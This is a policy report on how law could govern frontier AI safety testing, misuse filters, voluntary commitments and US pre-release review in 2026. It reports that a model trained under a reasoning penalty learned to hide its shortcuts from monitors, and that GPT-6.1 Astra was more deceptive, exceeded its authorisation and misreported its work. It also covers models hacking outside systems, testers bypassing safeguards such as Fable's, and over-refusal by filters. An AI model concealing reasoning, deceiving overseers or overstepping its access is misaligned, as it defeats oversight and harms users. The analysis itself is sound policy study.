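Evaluators find it even harder to test a model's tendencies, such as whether it would deceive its developers or resist their control (misalignment). In its August report, Anthropic argued that the danger from misalignment was low, having rated it "very low" in its previous report. The company argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it had missed was very unlikely. It also expected its monitoring and security to stop much of the remaining danger.

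METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

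The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. But the company removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, which if anything makes the criticism more credible. The criticism mainly implies that the reassurance is temporary. If the risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, the argument for low risk weakens as they improve, and METR's measurements show them improving quickly.

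METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A competent company and a competent reviewer with extensive access can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed the company's own threshold, which is a reason not to let companies be the only judges of their thresholds.

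### Filters against biological and cyber misuse

The most common safeguard against misuse is a classifier, usually a smaller AI model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Its value depends on how much harm it stops, how many legitimate requests it wrongly blocks and how much it costs to run.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of filters designed mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a trial with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round the safeguards, 86 per cent succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4 per cent against a protected one. The filters refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and added 23.7 per cent to running costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an improved version that refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests and added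 about 1 per cent to costs. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, and none got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Outside tests give less favorable results but also show safeguards improving. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. For biological misuse, this took its experts about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Good filters therefore delay skilled, determined attackers and probably stop most people with less skill or patience. The feared attacks are rare, so nobody can say how many the filters have prevented. Testers instead have to measure effectiveness by the attempts that get through.

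When dangerous requests are rare, even a very accurate filter refuses far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose that one request in a million comes from someone trying to build a weapon, and that a filter blocks 95 per cent of those and 0.05 per cent of all others. It will block about 500 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Some users may also face a much higher rate of mistaken refusals than the average. If one request in a thousand concerns advanced biology and all the mistaken refusals fall on those, about half of the requests about advanced biology will be refused.

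In an October 2026 public reply to a critic, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei acknowledged that catching nearly all dangerous requests meant many false alarms, despite months of work on the classifiers. He said that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He was defending his company's record, so he had reason to stress its sacrifices. But the competitive pressure he describes is the usual argument for mandatory safeguards, and it is strong here because someone refused by one company's filter can try another company's model.

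Anthropic tests its filters both for dangerous requests that get through and for harmless ones that are blocked, and any law on filters should require both tests. If a regulator counted only the dangerous requests that got through, a company could get a perfect score by refusing every question about biology. Anthropic has similarly noted that a model that always refuses to discuss self-harm scores well on a test of refusals but offers no support to a person in crisis.

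Hacking is harder to filter because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A company must understand a flaw to repair it, just as an attacker must understand it to exploit it. Anthropic had a Mythos-class model in February 2026 but gave access only to selected partners working on defence until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Amodei believes that the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its lead of several months, and that many companies used the time to secure their systems. Restricting access does not require a filter that can recognise intentions, but it lets a private company choose who gets protected early.

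Filters can also fail undetected. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its misuse classifier had lasted eleven months before the company noticed, and it raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for the earlier period. Under a rule that only required companies to have a filter, Anthropic would have counted as fully compliant throughout, much as Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist.

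Filters can't protect the public from a model whose weights anyone can download, because the user controls the computer it runs on. In tests up to February 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the more recent jumps as quickly. Haigh, citing AISI's reports, put the lag at four to six months and expected open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. Requiring filters from companies that run their own models therefore gives defenders time to patch and monitor their networks before open-weight models reach similar abilities.

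### A penalty that hid the problem

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or deception. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run that damaged this check. The developers meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, but by mistake the penalty also applied to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked much better than it had.

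Google's error was accidental, and the company cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Others have had similar trouble. Anthropic's August report discusses exposing models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot", according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

A legal requirement could have the same effect even if nobody made a mistake. If a law required companies to search their models' reasoning for signs of misconduct and fined them for each sign found, companies would have a reason to train the signs away. The regulator's figures would improve while the models became harder to supervise. This would be worse than token compliance, because a company might sincerely believe its model had improved.

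A law can avoid this by penalising companies for failing to look or for concealing what they find, but not for the finding itself. It could also require companies to disclose any training that rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning. That rule would have covered Google's accident, and complying would have taken little extra effort because Google disclosed the accident anyway.

### Which techniques a law could require

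In the table, "ready to require" means that a law could order companies to use the technique and attach consequences to a bad result. "Reporting only" means that companies should have to use it and report what they find, but a regulator should not yet set a pass mark.

| Technique | Grade | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of hacking ability on simulated networks | Ready to require | Success is hard to dispute, and an outside body can run the test quickly |
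| Tests of help with biological weapons | Reporting only | Evaluators can't try the real thing, and companies rarely explain their thresholds |
| Measures of general ability, such as time horizons | Reporting only | The trend is robust but the level is uncertain |
| Tests for deception and resistance to control | Not ready | They might miss a higher risk |
| Filters against biological misuse | Ready to require | Their errors are measurable and their cost is now low |
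| Filters against hacking | Reporting only | Defenders and attackers make similar requests |
| Searching a model's written reasoning for misconduct | Not ready | Penalties could teach models to hide it |

The hacking tests deserve their grade only if the law treats the two possible results differently. If a model breaks into the network, the law should impose a duty, such as stronger safeguards or restricted access, but a model that doesn't break in should get no certificate, for the reasons already given. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost only about $2,000. Building new ranges is expensive, but a public body can do it once for every company.

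The case for biological tests is weaker because evaluators have to estimate how much a model would help a novice from stand-ins such as written questions or supervised laboratory exercises. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with added safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That was a sensible response to an unclear result, and a law could adopt it by requiring a filter unless the company can show that the danger is absent. The requirement would then not depend on a precise test. The law should set the required result, as the 1970 exhaust limits did, and let the company choose the method. Outside testers would try to defeat the filter, and the company would report how many legitimate requests the filter refused.

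Tests for deception are a long way from this standard. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether a model scores well because it is safe or because its training taught it to do well on such tests. A compulsory pass mark would make the second explanation more likely. Legislators could instead give outside reviewers a right to the kind of access that METR had for its November review, and let them publish their conclusions without the company's permission.

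## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

AI companies developed most of these tests and filters before any law required them. Under the necessity condition, this counts against a mandate, because a legislature has little reason to compel what companies already do well. Companies made safety promises to governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and many have published their own safety frameworks. This record is long enough to judge whether promises work.

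### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company try to find dangers in their models by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and visual content, to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, to study risks to society, and to work on large problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same subjects took effect. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

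At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each committed to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, according to the text quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. Each company would choose its own thresholds, with advice from bodies such as its home government.

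Chinese companies made similar but vaguer promises. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, agreed in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five others signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves, but it has not published the results.

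### If-then commitments

The Seoul promise is a general form of what Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls an if-then commitment. Under such a commitment, if a model reaches a specified capability, the company delays it until specified protections are in place.

Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment in the Carnegie paper concerns a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. If a model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon, the company must ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to get such advice from the model and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights. If it cannot do both, it should not release the model or even store it, so it would probably have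 to pause development when warning signs appeared.

Companies can test only indirectly for the dangerous condition that triggers their commitments, for example by asking a model questions about biology. They infer that a model that does badly on these tests is far from meeting the condition. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the protections are required once a model comes close to the condition.

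People who expect AI to become dangerous soon and people who doubt it ever will can still agree on a commitment to add protections if testing finds a danger. The first group will expect the protections soon, while the second will expect to pay for little more than testing.

Karnofsky wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would set for themselves. He saw the commitments as prototypes for regulation, and thought rules based on the practical ones might be possible by about autumn 2026. He also suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause releasing a company if a rival without similar protections was close to building a more capable model.

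*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a critic's essay, argues that someone writing an if-then commitment in 2020 would probably have named deceptive behaviour by an AI as a reason to stop. Models have since behaved deceptively in tests, and companies have not stopped. The essay proposes that they act as if they had made the commitment in 2020 and pause now. This assumes that people in 2020 would have chosen the right conditions, which is doubtful. But the essay does identify a weakness in commitments that companies can edit themselves, since a company may decide that a condition was badly chosen just as it is about to be met.

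### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. They looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

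| Score | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. The six highest scorers are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and the other ten averaged about 40 per cent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged less than 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, the scores partly reflect what these companies would have done anyway.

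Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. On rewarding outsiders who report flaws, they averaged 34 per cent, and half scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for giving the government non-public information, and only they had red-teamed their models for every danger on the list. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps advertise them.

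A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so. This caveat matters most for the security of model weights, because companies have their own reasons to guard such valuable property, and describing the protection in detail could help a thief. Some signatories also hardly develop models. The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-made sound and pictures, is too high because half of the companies made no models that generate sound or pictures and mostly received the points by default.

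The scores are therefore a poor measure of how safely the companies behaved, but better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises. Almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, a careful search confirmed only about half of what the signatories had promised. Some promises, such as the one to advance privacy, were also too vague to check.

The 2023 commitments would probably fail the legal test that American regulators had to apply to the voluntary table saw standard, because nobody could show that companies complied.

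### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other companies later adopted similar ones. Its core was a set of if-then commitments, such as adding stricter protections if a model became able to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company could not add such protections in time.

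The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding protections for future models are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main reason is competition. If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. Gan's model of racing laboratories supports part of this argument, because in the model rivals slow only partway when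 one laboratory slows alone. But any laboratory that considers itself more careful than the others can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them pauses.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons that have little to do with rivals. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Some of the later protections may also be impossible for one company to provide. RAND, a research institute, describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

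*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, mentions a further problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing filters and security. It replaced its promise to pause with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments, and with risk reports every three to six months, such as the August report that METR reviewed. It also kept a narrower promise to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor with one can make a strong argument that it is safe and Anthropic cannot yet do the same.

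The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its commitments. Some decided that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. However, Anthropic's promise had always contained an exception. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. This weakens the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the promise was weaker than many people thought, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

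Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's revision of its policy but came to prefer it because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow. They still worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding the new reports. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. Anthropic's board approves each change to the policy, and nobody outside the company has to agree. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

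### OpenAI holds back a model

Companies have also kept models off the market when no law required it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, but the Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The week before the announcement, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools.

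Here OpenAI ran its own tests, got a bad result and acted on it, at some cost. But the faults would have harmed its own customers, who would have had an assistant that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after its models had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The delay was short, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Because OpenAI published no pass mark for these faults beforehand, outsiders cannot tell whether a slightly better model would have passed.

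OpenAI's record that year was mixed. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report published the day after OpenAI's announcement. It said that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

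Anthropic's limited release of Mythos is better evidence of restraint to protect outsiders, since many of the people at risk from the model's hacking ability were not Anthropic's customers. The company limited access within months of dropping its promise to pause, so its conduct was at times better than its written commitment.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's announcement, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The one-page text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to four layers of control:

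- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from gaining unintended access to technical systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

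The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" over time to turn these steps into law. The accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

In early December the White House and the companies added deadlines to the commitments. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance.

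Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and open to public verification. The Accord improves on the first two points, since it has a few concrete duties with deadlines and nearly all of its signatories build frontier models. It does less for public verification, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and none of the four layers includes publishing their findings. Outsiders will be able to learn in January whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn whether the auditor was satisfied.

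### Competition or learning

One explanation for this history is that companies make promises when they are easy to keep and drop them when keeping them would mean falling behind competitors. The other is that companies learn from experience which promises are unworkable and replace them with better ones.

Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop its filters against biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025, and some other companies then built similar ones. Anthropic also had difficulty with ambiguous thresholds, as shown by its later disagreement with METR about whether models had crossed one. But when it changed the policy, it kept the protections it had already paid for and gave up the ones that would have been most expensive. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change was due to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

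The clearest test of the two explanations would be how a company responds once a law also binds its rivals. If Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of competition, it should accept the old terms when everyone has to meet them. It should still object if the real problem was that the thresholds were unmeasurable and the protections unachievable. A smaller test, which needs no new law, would be a company holding back a profitable model because it passed a threshold published in advance, while a rival was selling an equally capable one. The danger would also have to fall mainly on outsiders rather than customers. GPT-6.1 Astra was not such a case, because its faults threatened customers and OpenAI had published no threshold for them.

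For now, competition seems the better explanation for the abandoned promise to pause, and learning for the move from fixed thresholds to broader risk reports. The difference matters to legislators because a law can relieve a company of the fear that its rivals will overtake it, but cannot make a vague threshold measurable or create security measures that do not yet exist. Companies have voluntarily produced tests, filters and published frameworks, so a law requiring only these would add less than its supporters might expect. Voluntary action has been least reliable when safety requires a company to stop while its competitors continue, so the necessity condition is easiest to meet there.

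### Why a company may want its rivals bound

A company that refuses to pause alone may still gain from a law that makes every company pause. In an invented example, three companies consider a three-month delay. A company that delays alone loses $3 billion as customers move to its rivals, but if all three delay, each loses only $1 billion. Each company's delay also reduces the expected losses of all three from an industry-wide disaster by $0.8 billion each. A company that delays alone is therefore $2.2 billion worse off, while under a common rule each company is $1.4 billion better off. Anthropic's own position has this form. It writes that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

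The companies could in theory agree on a delay among themselves, but competition law discourages this. Plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A statute ordering the delay would largely remove the antitrust risk.

A company's support for regulation does not prove that the regulation is good, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, and a weak federal law might protect them from stricter state laws. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic, by its own logic, should campaign harder for strong rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, says instead that companies should manage any safety risks themselves, and opponents of a slowdown warn that restrictions could let China overtake the United States.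 An American law would bind a company's American rivals but not its Chinese ones, so a company that now says it cannot pause alone could still argue that the United States cannot pause alone.

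## The US government's pre-release testing programme of 2026

Voluntary commitments leave release decisions to companies, but in the summer of 2026 the US government gained a large say in them without any new law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary programme for testing the most capable models before release and ruled out compulsory licensing. By the end of June, officials had forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. Anthropic received an order backed by penalties and OpenAI received only a request, but critics saw both as part of the same unofficial licensing system.

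### Mythos and the testing agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. In the system card, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic attributed the decision to the large increase in the model's abilities. The main worry was hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. Anthropic gave access to the model to a consortium called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon's cloud business, so that defenders could repair their software first.

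Anthropic wrote that it would not release Mythos more widely until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers, which it planned to try on a less capable model. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, wrote on his blog that the delay was a reasonable trade-off. Officials later used Mythos as the standard for deciding which models needed the government's attention.

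On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The announcement mentions sharing information and encouraging voluntary improvements, but no power to stop a release.

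### The order of 2 June

Trump had been due to sign a similar order in late May but postponed it hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the draft gave the government 90 days to review a model and the final version gave it 30. The text of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to set up the following within 60 days:

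- A classified benchmark would measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, after consulting other officials, which models were capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A voluntary framework would let developers ask whether a model they were building was covered. They could then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

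Section 3(c) adds that nothing in these provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. More importantly, the benchmark determines which models the government examines, but the order contains no standard for deciding whether a covered model's safeguards are good enough for release. A purely voluntary programme doesn't need one, because no company can fail, but once officials start asking companies to wait, the companies need to know what would end the wait.

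The order sets no penalty for companies that stay out of the programme, but lawyers at Skadden warned clients that such companies might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests, for the public. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

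Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

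At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either version, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

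The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She argued that defenders ask AI models the same sort of questions every day.

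In the government's account, which White House adviser David Sacks posted on X, a trusted partner found the flaw, officials asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks wrote that the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. If this is right, the government tried a milder request before issuing the order. Both the government and Anthropic are interested parties, but only Anthropic published technical tests to support its account.

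The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of serious flaws. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

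### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick based the shutdown on export law, not on the June executive order. Under export law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had used them fairly regularly for sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that no government had previously used American export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

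The rule that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but his letter covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that a foreigner who uses a model has received an export at all. The user gets answers to questions but never receives the model's weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated such cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. But the rules don't count it as an export when a foreigner in the United States is given a program's machine-readable code, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, recover the original instructions from it.

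Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government's authority was at least plausible, because answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. Justifying a ban on all foreign use would then require showing that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the disputed fact. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls had not traditionally covered it. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

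### OpenAI's limited release

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. According to the same report, Lutnick also wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

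OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for about 20 companies. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected a staggered release, but not one in which the government had to approve each customer (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI assessed the model as below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked.

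OpenAI wrote that it did not want this process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It complied because it thought complying was the quickest way to a general release. The administration dropped its restrictions in early July after technical tests and talks, and GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. The restriction was voluntary in law, since OpenAI was under no licence requirement and faced no stated penalty, but the company had just seen what happened to a rival that refused a similar request.

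Anthropic also had its own reasons to avoid a long fight. It relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A person familiar with the episode told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

### The framework that nobody could read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, and officials went through it with AI companies at the White House on 4 August. The administration did not plan to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

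Public information about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are "state of the art" and pose a "national security risk", but a person familiar with the briefing said that it defined neither term clearly. The companies' staff would have only limited access to a model during the review. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

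### Licensing without a pass mark

When Trump signed the order, former White House adviser Dean Ball argued that it would turn into involuntary licensing. After the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that he had been right. He complained that nobody knew what a company had to show, and the administration did not know either. CAISI was the obvious body to write a standard, but officials had dismissed its new head within days, and its remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

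Ball also explained that a laboratory earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay loses it some of its highest earnings. Developers also improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do before its release. He worried that limiting the best models to approved users would strengthen companies and officials who were already powerful.

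He was about to join OpenAI, whose model the government was restricting as he wrote. He disclosed this and said his views were not the company's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also broadly supported his preferred alternative, private auditors certified by the government. But there is other evidence for his factual claim. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to ask Lutnick what standards he had applied to Fable, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would lead him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Companies would have needed the same answers to comply.

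However, Ball's prediction was too pessimistic. He expected the government to refuse every general release until a standard existed, but both models were widely available by 9 July, before the framework was finished. Companies could evidently get permission by negotiating, which was less damaging than a standing refusal, though it favoured companies with good access to senior officials.

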